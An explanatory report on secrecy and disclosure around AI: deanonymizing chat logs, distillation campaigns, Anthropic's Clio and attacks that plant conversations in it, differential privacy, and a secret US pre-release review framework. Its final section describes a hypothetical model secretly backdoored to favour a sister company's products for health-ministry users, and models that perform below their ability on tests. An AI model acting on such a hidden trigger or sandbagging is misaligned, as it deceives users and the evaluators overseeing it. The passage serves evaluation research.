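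*Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) later measured how much information it takes to identify a person's record in film ratings that Netflix had released without names. Eight of a subscriber's ratings, with dates accurate to within two weeks, were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two of the eight ratings were wrong. An attacker would still have to obtain those ratings, but people often talk publicly about films they have seen.

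Conversations contain much more detail than film ratings do, and language models have made it easier to identify people from such details. Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Tianshi Li (2026) gave 24 of the interviews with scientists to widely available models that could search the web. She linked six to specific published research, and so to its authors. Scientists who talk about their own papers are easier to trace than most people, so this one-in-four rate isn't an estimate for ordinary chats. But companies that discuss an unusual product or a pending deal are also easy to trace, and they have more to lose.

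The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, has drafted a stricter test of anonymity. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) summarizes the test as requiring that nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to information held elsewhere, or infer anything specific about that person. The bank's conversation would fail all three parts even with every name deleted. A reader could isolate the deal by its size, link it to the target's published accounts, and infer the client's highest price. If editors also blurred the figures, readers could no longer check the model's arithmetic, which was one reason to publish the transcript.

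### What rivals could learn from the answers

The developer has its own reason to keep logs private. Rivals train their models on its model's answers, a practice called distillation that has become a very large business.

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, it accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It published its next account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in September. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the new figure as more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba alone. These came from more than 3,500 accounts, or about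 43,000 exchanges per account. Alibaba didn't immediately respond to Reuters.

The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting "billions of tokens" from American models since late 2024, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies and Anthropic both have an interest in the conclusion, and outsiders can't check Anthropic's attributions. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the figures don't show how much distillation matters to China's AI industry overall. The practice isn't limited to Chinese companies. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted in court to training xAI's models on OpenAI's outputs.

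Public logs would make all this effort unnecessary. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and outside economists, puts ChatGPT's traffic at about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. At that rate, users send 151 million messages in roughly an hour and a half. A rival would prefer to choose its own questions, and most of those messages would teach its model little. But it could pick out the difficult ones without creating fake accounts or paying for the answers.

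The most valuable part is the written reasoning, because a model trained on it learns how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. For its 2025 paper on the R1 model, DeepSeek trained an existing model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples that R1 had produced, most of them with the reasoning written out. The trained model solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 47% for a model of the same size that learned by trial and error without R1's examples.

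When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it showed users only a summary of the reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Other American developers have also hidden or summarized their models' reasoning. The agencies' advisory describes extracting reasoning as one of the more advanced tactics, and Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the advisory suggests limiting the depth of reasoning as one defense. The advisory also suggests that providers route suspected accounts to weaker models without telling them. An innocent heavy user could then get worse answers and never learn why, so efforts to prevent distillation can make AI services less transparent even to paying customers.

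Hiding the reasoning also has a drawback for the public, because a summary may leave out the sentence that shows the model made up a figure. A user who wants to check an answer would often be better off with the full text. This hardly matters for the bank's conversation, since the bank wouldn't want either version published.

### How Clio turns conversations into statistics

Much of what the public wants to know concerns patterns across many conversations, and a company can publish those without publishing a single transcript. Anthropic built Clio for this purpose. Suppose a warehouse worker pastes in a dismissal letter that names his manager, and asks Claude how to appeal. Clio would handle the conversation in these steps:

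1. A language model reads the conversation and answers a fixed question about it, such as what the user wants done. It has instructions to leave out private details, so it might write "the user wants help appealing a dismissal".
2. Software converts that sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups it with similar sentences from other conversations.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
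4. Another model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. A further check by a model removes any description that still contains private information.
6. Clio arranges the surviving groups under broader headings, and analysts see only the headings, descriptions and totals.

Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly enough to include information about a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff. When they tested their system, Clio, on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final groups. On 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew in advance, Clio reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Running Clio costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

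"Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use" analyzed a million conversations from Claude's free and individual paid plans. Building web and mobile applications was the largest category, at over 10%. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to concern elderly care. Some results were awkward for Anthropic, including the finding that its safety filters had flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group of requests for role-play with sensitive themes and no limits.

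The published results exclude business customers, so the bank wouldn't appear in them. Clio also misses rare events by design. In the lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, the 377 messages that OpenAI's systems had flagged came from one account, so Clio would have dropped them at the third step or merged them into a much larger group about distress. For its own safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum group sizes and can trace results back to accounts, so it sees a good deal that no aggregate report will show.

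### ChatGPT's users, and conversations that people donated

Chatterji and colleagues used a simpler method for OpenAI. They drew about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, leaving out business accounts, users under 18, and people who had opted out of having their chats used for training. They removed personal details automatically and had language models sort the messages into predefined categories. No researcher read the messages. Practical guidance, looking for information, and writing made up nearly 80% of use, and the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year. Computer programming accounted for 4.2%, whereas Tamkin and colleagues had put coding at 15–25% of conversations in Claude's traffic and two public datasets. The studies define their categories differently and the products attract different people, so neither figure describes AI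 use in general.

It also doesn't show how often the answers were wrong or did harm. Reports like these reflect real use, but they "often answer the lab's questions", as Anthropic (2026) admits. The same announcement says that three outside research groups had used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study their own questions. A company may also have commercial reasons to withhold usage data, because competitors could learn about its customers from them. But it can choose to answer harder questions. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With more than 800 million users, that is over a million people a week. OpenAI decided what counted as a sign and when to publish the number, and nobody outside could repeat the calculation. Still, without exposing any user, the estimate gave the public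 a far better idea of the size of the problem than one family's lawsuit could.

The wording of a question can also distort the answers. Anthropic warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a fault in every conversation, it will find one in each, however small. In another of its examples, Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running and might conclude that a user dislikes it because he asked for book recommendations. Because the transcripts are confidential, readers of the published totals cannot detect such errors.

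Donated conversations avoid that problem, because anybody can read them. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations from some 200,000 users, who agreed to the publication of their chats in return for free access through a public website. Outsiders can run any analysis they like on it and check the results against the text.

People who donate their chats are a self-selected group. Tamkin and colleagues found many requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat, and many users testing the model's limits in LMSYS-1M-Chat, a similar collection. People with a legal dispute or a takeover bid have little reason to discuss it on a site that will publish what they type. Outside researchers tested their questions on WildChat, which leans toward casual and creative use, and Anthropic found that some questions that worked well there produced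 misleading categories on real Claude conversations. Donated chats are therefore good for developing a method but rather poor evidence about how people use AI at work.

### Can a summary give somebody away?

Before releasing the three groups' results, Anthropic gave them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London and asked the specialists to identify someone. They had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credit. Anthropic reports that they couldn't identify any user. They did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source software project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

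Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue in *CLIOPATRA* that the audit was too lenient. They attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers by planting conversations in the data. The targets were artificial medical chats mixed with real chats from WildChat. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats, and the answers the attack gave were nearly always right. Clio's automated check failed to detect major leaks.

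Anthropic had considered planted conversations and judged them possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. It announces the sampling period only after a study, and an attacker's conversations would have to be picked in a random sample of a very large volume of traffic. The 65% is therefore best read as what could happen if those obstacles failed, and Annamalai and colleagues found fewer vulnerable chats as the total grew. But Anthropic has itself described distillation by groups that push millions of conversations through thousands of false accounts. The difficulty of the attack is weak protection if such a group wants a particular person's medical history.

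### The price of hiding one conversation, or one firm

Annamalai and colleagues want a mathematical guarantee instead of layers of precautions. The best-known one is differential privacy, which requires that a published result would have been almost as likely if any one record had been missing from the data. For every possible result:

probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it

In differential privacy, the number ε (epsilon) sets how strongly each record is protected. At ε = 1, adding or removing a record can raise or lower the probability of any result by a factor of at most 2.7, so a reader learns little about whether the record was there. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Tamkin and colleagues found such guarantees difficult to apply to Clio because it produces written descriptions, but applying them to a count is easy.

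Suppose an AI company wants to publish how many of a million conversations concerned corporate finance, and the true number is 20,000. It adds random noise from the Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak. The scale of the noise has to be the most that one record could change the count, divided by ε. Here each record is a conversation, which can change the count by at most 1, so at ε = 1 the scale is 1. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is about 1.4 times the scale, so the company might publish 20,001 or 19,998, an error too small to matter.

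That protects a single conversation, but the bank may have had 5,000 of them. Without the bank the count would be 15,000, and noise of 1 or 2 does nothing to conceal a gap of that size. To hide whether the bank was a customer at all, the company has to treat all 5,000 conversations as one record, and the noise grows in proportion:

| What the noise hides, at ε = 1 | Scale | Standard deviation | Usual error (95% of the time) |
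|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 1 | 1.4 | up to 3 |
| A firm, if no firm counts for more than 50 conversations | 50 | 71 | up to 150 |
| A firm with up to 5,000 conversations | 5,000 | About 7,100 | up to 15,000 |

In the last case, the company might publish anything from 5,000 to 35,000 for a true count of 20,000. The same noise would change a count of 2 million by less than 1%, so a very large provider could publish a few broad totals with little loss of accuracy and still hide its biggest customers.

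The noise would make detailed breakdowns uninformative. If the company divided the million conversations among 100 topics, most of the table would be noise. Each topic would contain 10,000 conversations on average, but its count would need as much noise as the count of all million, because all of the bank's conversations might fall under that one topic.

The company can make the error small by counting no more than 50 conversations from any firm, as in the middle row of the table. But the bank's 5,000 conversations then count as 50, so the total is a much worse measure of how much work firms hand over to AI. It would still give a fair idea of how widely firms use AI for a task.

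## What governments keep secret about AI, and on what grounds

Governments keep secrets about AI as customers, as guardians of dangerous information and as reviewers of new models. Some of what their officials type into AI systems would be more dangerous to publish than any takeover bid. Security agencies also try to keep certain facts, such as the details of how a model helped someone break into a computer system, from people who might use them. And since the summer of 2026 the American government has examined new models before their release, under rules that it won't publish. A good reason for secrecy in one role may have little force in another. For example, an army's need to hide next week's troop movements doesn't explain why a company can't read the rules for reviewing its model.

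### The state as a user

An official's prompt can reveal a plan before anyone carries it out. It can also reveal a source if it includes material from an intelligence report, because such reports often contain something that only a few people knew. A soldier or an informant could die if these prompts became public, whereas the bank in the takeover example would lose money. Few people dispute this, and lawmakers have mostly responded by exempting military and intelligence uses entirely from their disclosure rules.

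Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and the exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies. But if a police force starts using a military system against ordinary crime, the act does apply to that use, because the system's purpose is no longer exclusively military. California's AB 2013 exempts defense systems that only federal bodies can use.

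The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records, which probably include its AI prompts, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified for national security. Exemption 3 protects information that another statute makes confidential, Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential business information, and Exemption 5 covers legal advice and internal deliberation.

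Civilian agencies have to publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. The 2024 inventories listed more than 1,700 uses. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to publish one, and other agencies leave out AI in national security systems. The federal rules on buying language models have a similar exception. Under a December 2025 memo from the White House budget office, a vendor may have to tell the agency about its system prompts and filters, but The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) reports that the memo doesn't apply to national security systems. For those systems, the memo only encourages agencies to follow the rules where practicable.

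The main objection to these exclusions is that they depend on who uses the AI, or for what, rather than on whether a particular fact is sensitive. An American can look up a civilian agency's tool for sorting letters from the public, but no public inventory shows whether the military uses a language model to rank targets, where a mistake could kill somebody. The military could disclose whether it has such a tool, and how often it failed in tests, without publishing its prompts.

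### A defense ministry's prompts, published a day later

Suppose a country's defense ministry uses a commercial model for office work, and a law requires it to publish every prompt at noon the next day, without the names of people, places or units. One week's file includes these:

| Prompt, without names | What an adversary could infer the next day | Value to the adversary after five years |
|---|---|---|
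| A medical officer asks how many malaria tablets 600 people need for eight weeks | The size, length and likely climate of a deployment | Little, once the deployment is over |
| A clerk asks for a letter in French, requesting permission for four transport planes to cross a country's airspace on the 19th | The date and part of the route | Little |
| An engineer asks why a radar's cooling pump fails above 40°C | A weakness in equipment now in use | High, if the radar is still in service |
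| An analyst asks for a summary of a report on a private meeting in a rival government | Somebody in or near the room is passing on what was said | High, while the rival can still punish the source |

The first two prompts together suggest that 600 people will soon fly to a malarial region near a French-speaking country, probably around the 19th, even though none of the prompts contains a plan. If the radar is going with them, the adversary also knows when it is likely to fail. American courts call this the mosaic argument, and they have often let agencies withhold harmless-looking records because of what someone could piece together from them.

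Data other than prompts has revealed military information in a similar way. In November 2017 the fitness company Strava published a world map of its users' runs and bicycle rides, with no names on it. Two months later a student noticed that the map showed the outlines of military bases in Syria and Afghanistan, where hardly anyone except foreign soldiers used the app.

The intelligence source is in the most danger. Suppose 200 officials in the rival government might attend such meetings, and the ministry's prompts describe two of them, each attended by the source and five others. If attendance were random, there would be only about a 12% chance that any of the five others at the first meeting was also at the second, so two prompts would usually leave one suspect. In practice the same few officials tend to attend the same meetings, so an investigator would need more than two prompts, but a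 daily file would keep supplying them.

Delaying publication by five years would remove most of the harm from releasing the first two prompts, and historians or a parliamentary inquiry could then use them to study the deployment. The delay wouldn't protect the source, and it would protect the radar only if the ministry had repaired or retired it by then. American classification rules also allow different periods for different secrets. Under Executive Order 13526, which has governed classification since 2009, officials set a date or event at which secrecy ends, normally within 10 years and at most 25, but they can protect the identity of a human source for 50 years or more.

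So the right delay depends on the content of each prompt, and somebody with a security clearance would have to read every prompt to set its delay. That would be a huge job for a large ministry. The ministry could much more easily let an auditor read a random sample and publish how often staff relied on a wrong answer.

### Facts that would help an attacker

In its role of protecting the public, the state worries about dangerous facts no matter who holds them, including facts about a company's product. In a hypothetical test, a model advises a beginner through 30 steps of work with a virus. Publishing the finding that the model gave useful help with 12 steps would warn the public, but publishing the transcript in which it corrects the mistake that usually defeats beginners would help readers make the virus. For cyberattacks, the equivalent of that transcript might be a working method of breaking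 into software that hospitals use.

The case for withholding such transcripts is strong because few people need them and publication cannot be undone. The public can still be warned about attempted misuse without learning the science involved. For example, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had stopped several potential attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons.

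A software flaw usually needs to stay secret only until users have installed a fix. The American government has a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, announced in July 2026, to help AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure find and fix such flaws. Secrecy about a flaw in a model's knowledge of biology has no such end point, because the human body can't be patched like a program.

The main objection is that defenders need many of the same facts, and officials may have no good way to get those facts to them. In 2011 an American biosecurity board asked two scientific journals to leave out the methods of studies that had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The board wanted vetted scientists to get the full details, but nobody had a workable system for choosing them and sending them the papers. In March 2012, after seeing revised versions, the board changed its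 mind, and the journals later published both papers in full. A detailed test of an AI model would raise the same problem, though a dangerous transcript is usually easier to remove from a test report than methods are from a scientific paper.

Officials can also abuse the guardian's argument. Executive Order 13526 forbids them to classify information in order to hide a violation of the law or avoid embarrassment. But the official who decides what to classify may be the one who broke the law or would be embarrassed, and outsiders who see only a blank page can't easily tell whether the information was withheld for a legitimate reason.

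### A review before release

The state's third role, as a reviewer of models, gives it a reason to hide its tests. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to answer them, or to fail them convincingly, and the score would then be a poor measure of what the model can do. A foreign government could also learn from the questions which AI skills worry American intelligence agencies, and perhaps which software flaws those agencies know about. But outsiders cannot tell whether a secret test is any good. Secrecy can also extend from the questions to the rules on who takes the test, how long it lasts and what happens afterward, as it did under Executive Order 14409.

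President Trump called off an earlier signing of the AI executive order because he didn't want to slow innovation, CBS News reports. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, a May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its release. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days. The version Trump signed on 2 June gives the government up to 30 days.

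The order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave a group of officials 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks and related tasks. If a model scores above a threshold, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence and protects military networks, can designate it a "covered frontier model". The other was a voluntary framework that would let a developer:

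- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets it
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that would receive the model early.

The order adds that none of this authorizes compulsory licensing. But events soon showed that companies had reason to cooperate. On 12 June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive under export-control law, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of power. The directive barred all foreigners, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off all its customers because it couldn't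 easily separate the foreign ones.

The department lifted the directive on 30 June. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to limit its new models to partners the government had vetted. The export-control directive didn't rely on Executive Order 14409, but *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from the British defense think tank RUSI, draws the lesson for companies that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded".

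### Who has seen the framework

The administration finished the framework by 1 August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would get the details. Protect Democracy quotes an unnamed White House official telling Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House gave reporters no official reason.

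On 4 August officials went over the framework with invited companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) adds Google, and Axios reports that staff from the chip designer Nvidia also took part. Officials told companies they planned a public event later that month to promote the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

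Most of what the public knows comes from people at those meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". The framework leaves out models whose weights anyone can download, though Mitchell reports that officials were considering adding them. Protect Democracy's filing, which relies on press reports, describes a 30-day review in a high-security environment. Officials from several parts of the administration would test the model, a log would record all access to it, and the developer's own employees would have limited access.

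In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Gold (2026) first reported their letter in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. Stan (2026) says in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that two advocacy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, led the effort. The coalition argues that secrecy helps the biggest companies because officials mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the meetings. Semafor found a similar worry in the industry, that companies that were not briefed may not volunteer for a review they know so little about.

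The claim about incumbents is more convincing for the choice of trusted partners than for the review itself. Few small companies can build a model that would need reviewing, but many would like early access to one. A security firm could lose customers because a rival got access a month earlier, and never learn the reason.

The reviews are equally hard for the public to follow. According to CBS News, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results, or even disclose that a review took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it and called the process "productive". In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models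 with foreign governments.

### Sixty pages, none released

Protect Democracy requested the framework under FOIA on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists the defendants as the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices, one for science policy and one for cybersecurity. In September the two sides reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request.

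On 30 October the Trump administration refused to release any information on its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of what it withheld. Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but The Information confirms the refusal.

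| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (another statute), 5 (internal advice) |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters naming trusted partners to AI companies, June to September | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (business information) |

The government's reasons for secrecy differ in strength. Its case for withholding the draft order seems fairly ordinary, since the draft includes discussion of legal authority with the Justice Department's lawyers, and courts usually protect such advice. Its case for withholding the names of the trusted partners also has some merit, because the government says it derived them from confidential customer lists, which can be trade secrets. But once officials help decide who gets a powerful model first, the choice is also a government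 decision, and the public has a better claim to know about that than about who buys what from Anthropic.

Withholding the framework itself is harder to justify. The White House official's remark in August implied that it was unclassified, and the executive order requires only the testing process to be classified. The official may have been mistaken, or the document may repeat a classified threshold. If officials classified the framework after Protect Democracy's request, Executive Order 13526 required the agency's leadership to direct the classification of that specific document. FOIA also requires an agency to release whatever it can reasonably separate from the secret parts. The government says that it can't separate anything, which is a strong claim about a seven-page document that it has shown to several companies.

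Exemption 5 doesn't fit well either. It protects the advice that leads to a decision more than the decision itself, and in 1975 the Supreme Court held that agencies can't use it to hide the rules they apply. The government also invokes a privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington rejected that claim for a presidential directive on foreign aid, because the White House had distributed it well beyond the president's advisers. The AI framework has also gone beyond those advisers, to private companies.

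Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November. The judge may read the documents in private before deciding, though judges often defer to the government when it claims that disclosure would endanger national security.

### Published thresholds and classified methods

Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, thinks the government could keep its tests secret and still publish the rules. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (2026), she accepts that officials have good reason to review models before release. But she points out that the government has for decades published the export-control thresholds that determine when companies need permission, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

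Encryption is the clearest example of how a government can publish a technical threshold without revealing its secrets. American export rules generally apply to common types of encryption with keys longer than 56 bits. A software company can use that number to tell whether it has to check the rules, and publishing it doesn't reveal how the NSA breaks codes. Rules on computer chips use published performance figures in the same way.

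AI models have no simple measure like an encryption key's length. Their skill at cyberattacks shows up only in tests, and a developer that knew the exact score that triggers a review might weaken its model just enough to avoid one. De Mooy therefore suggests a public screen followed by a classified test. The screen could list categories of dangerous ability or set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, a developer planning to train a model with 1 trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens could multiply those two numbers together and then by six to get 1.2 × 10²⁶. It would then know before training began that the government would want to review the model.

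She admits that computing power is a crude measure. Better algorithms produce the same abilities with less of it, and a little extra training afterward can make a model much more dangerous without putting it over the threshold. So the government would also need to look for such changes and update the screen. This weakens the comparison with encryption, but the classified test could still catch what the screen missed, provided the government could call in models below the threshold.

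Her other four questions are about procedure: how long a review can last, who chooses the organizations with early access, how a developer can appeal, and what the public will learn. De Mooy wants a fixed time limit, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific law. She also wants a short list of possible outcomes, written reasons for each decision, and yearly figures on the number, length and results of the reviews. When she wrote in August, about 100 organizations had early access to models, but the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

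Publishing any of this seems unlikely to help an attacker. The fixed deadline might cause trouble if testers found something alarming on day 29 and no law clearly let them stop the release. Keeping the deadline secret wouldn't solve that problem, which calls for a better law. The EU already publishes this kind of rule. RUSI notes that Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act set out the EU AI Office's powers to demand documents, test general-purpose models and bring in independent experts. The AI Office can use those powers without publishing its test questions.

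### Models that stay inside companies

Reviewing models before release does little about those that developers plan to keep internal. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that this may increasingly be the case for the most capable systems. Developers have always tested new models privately for some months before releasing them. As models get better at AI research, companies have another reason to keep their best ones to themselves, because selling them would give competitors the same help with research.

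Such an internal model would be especially attractive to thieves. Someone who steals a public model gets, at best, a model the leader has already improved on, while a stolen internal model could put a foreign laboratory level with the leader and help it build the next one. Companies may not be ready to prevent such a theft. The essay cites a five-level security scale from the research organization RAND, on which level 5 would withstand the world's best attackers. In 2025 Google described its protection for Gemini 2.5 as in line with level 2. Level 5 security could slow research and cost more than a company could justify alone, so competition gives each company a reason to spend too little.

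Keeping a model inside the company also removes the usual ways of finding faults, because customers cannot report problems and independent researchers cannot test it. The model may meanwhile write the company's code and help train its successors, so a fault or a saboteur's change could pass from one model to the next.

AI Frontiers concludes that the government should require companies to report on their most capable internal models, how they use them and how they protect them. It doesn't ask for these reports to be public. Security plans should clearly stay secret, because they could show a thief a company's weak points. The case for hiding a model's existence or a failed safety test is weaker, because foreign intelligence services already know which few companies to attack.

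Executive Order 14409 may not cover these models. It counts the 30 days back from the date a developer plans to give its model to trusted partners, and an internal model may never have such a date. A developer could still ask whether its model was covered. But it would have a reason not to ask, because it might have to stop using its best research tool for a month if the reported limits on employees' access are accurate. California officials would still get the developer's confidential summaries of internal risks.

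### Who can check a claim of secrecy

If only the government sees the most sensitive facts about AI, somebody has to check that it isn't hiding its own mistakes. The nearest candidates are inspectors general, who work inside federal agencies, have a legal right to see agency records, and report to both Congress and the agency's head. De Mooy proposes requiring reviewers who fail to publish what they should to notify an inspector general or Congress. The NSA's inspector general could examine the agency's secret benchmark, and the Commerce Department's could ask why the department gave Anthropic ninety minutes.

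But the White House has no inspector general, and one of its offices answered the request for the framework. The defense secretary can also stop an inspector general's inquiry to protect national security, but must give Congress the reasons. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once. A judge later found that he had broken the law but didn't reinstate them.

Congressional committees have more power because they can demand documents, question officials behind closed doors and cut an agency's budget. In August 2026 Congress began asking why the Commerce Department's small AI testing center had stopped publishing its assessments, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and have promised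 many investigations, including into AI companies and their ties to the White House. How much they will find out is uncertain. Some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees, and a committee run by the president's party has less reason to investigate.

Even a determined legislator may be unable to tell the public what he has learned. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned to discover how the government was secretly interpreting a surveillance law, but he couldn't explain what he meant. The public found out two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of people.

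Outside experts with security clearances can sometimes say more. After Snowden's leak, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body with access to secret files, reported on the phone-records program and found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. A similar board could read the NSA's benchmark, compare it with the results for several models, and publish an opinion on whether the tests measured anything useful. Its members would need both clearances and an understanding of AI, and few people have both. The government could also withdraw their clearances or refuse to let them publish a passage. The privacy board lost its quorum in January 2025, when Trump removed three of its members.

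Secrets can also expire automatically, without anyone having to argue for their release. A framework classified in July 2026 would be released in 2036 under the normal 10-year limit, or in 2051 under the 25-year limit. By then the models it governed will be obsolete, and any company it treated unfairly may no longer exist. Agencies also ask for extensions and are slow to review old files. For AI, expiry could depend on events instead. The government could publish a cyber test once it had stopped using the questions and software makers had fixed the flaws, perhaps within a year or two. Executive Order 13526 already lets officials tie declassification to an event, but an official who wants to keep the test secret can choose a distant date instead.

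## How researchers and outside evaluators get access

Companies hold most of what people want to know about frontier AI, and the usual compromise is to show it to a few selected outsiders. These outsiders test a model or read internal documents, and how much they learn depends on what the company lets them see and do. They then publish their conclusions within agreed limits.

In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane proposed "structured access", in which a developer lets people use a model through an interface that limits what they can do, without publishing the model's weights. A year later Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager asked what researchers would need from such an interface. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites their work as part of the evidence that existing interfaces gave too little depth and flexibility for much research and testing. Developers had reasons to limit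 access, since deeper access makes a model easier to steal or misuse.

Writers usually sort access into "black-box" (the outsider sees only inputs and outputs), "grey-box" (some of the model's internals as well) and "white-box" (everything in the model). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, added "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built and released the system. The labels don't have fixed meanings, so it is clearer to ask what an evaluator can do. For example, Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further) as white-box access, whereas *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts it as grey-box.

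### One suspicion at each level of access

Suppose a model advises officials in many countries on buying software. Someone at the developer has secretly trained it to favor a sister company's products whenever the user seems to work for a health ministry. An outside evaluator suspects a hidden bias but doesn't know what triggers it.

With **ordinary queries**, she can ask the public product anything and read the answers. This is enough to find common faults, such as invented citations, but not a rare trigger. If one question in 100,000 sounds as if it came from a health ministry, 10,000 random questions give her only about a 10% chance of asking one that does. She would then have to notice that the recommendation was odd. *Expanding External Access* warns that black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular input sets off. She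 also can't easily tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter.

The developer can offer **queries with safeguards lifted** by turning off the filters and supplying a "helpful-only" version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. The evaluator can then measure what the model could do for a criminal who got past the safeguards, such as how far it gets in a cyberattack. She learns little about how well the safeguards work, so she would need to test the ordinary version too. Lifting the safeguards doesn't help with the ministry case, because the model never refused to answer.

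**Fine-tuning** lets an outside evaluator train the model on her own examples. A model that did badly on a test may do much better afterward, which gives her a better idea of its upper limits and may reveal that it had been performing below its ability. She could also find out how few examples it takes to bias the model toward one supplier, though this would show only that someone could have introduced such a bias.

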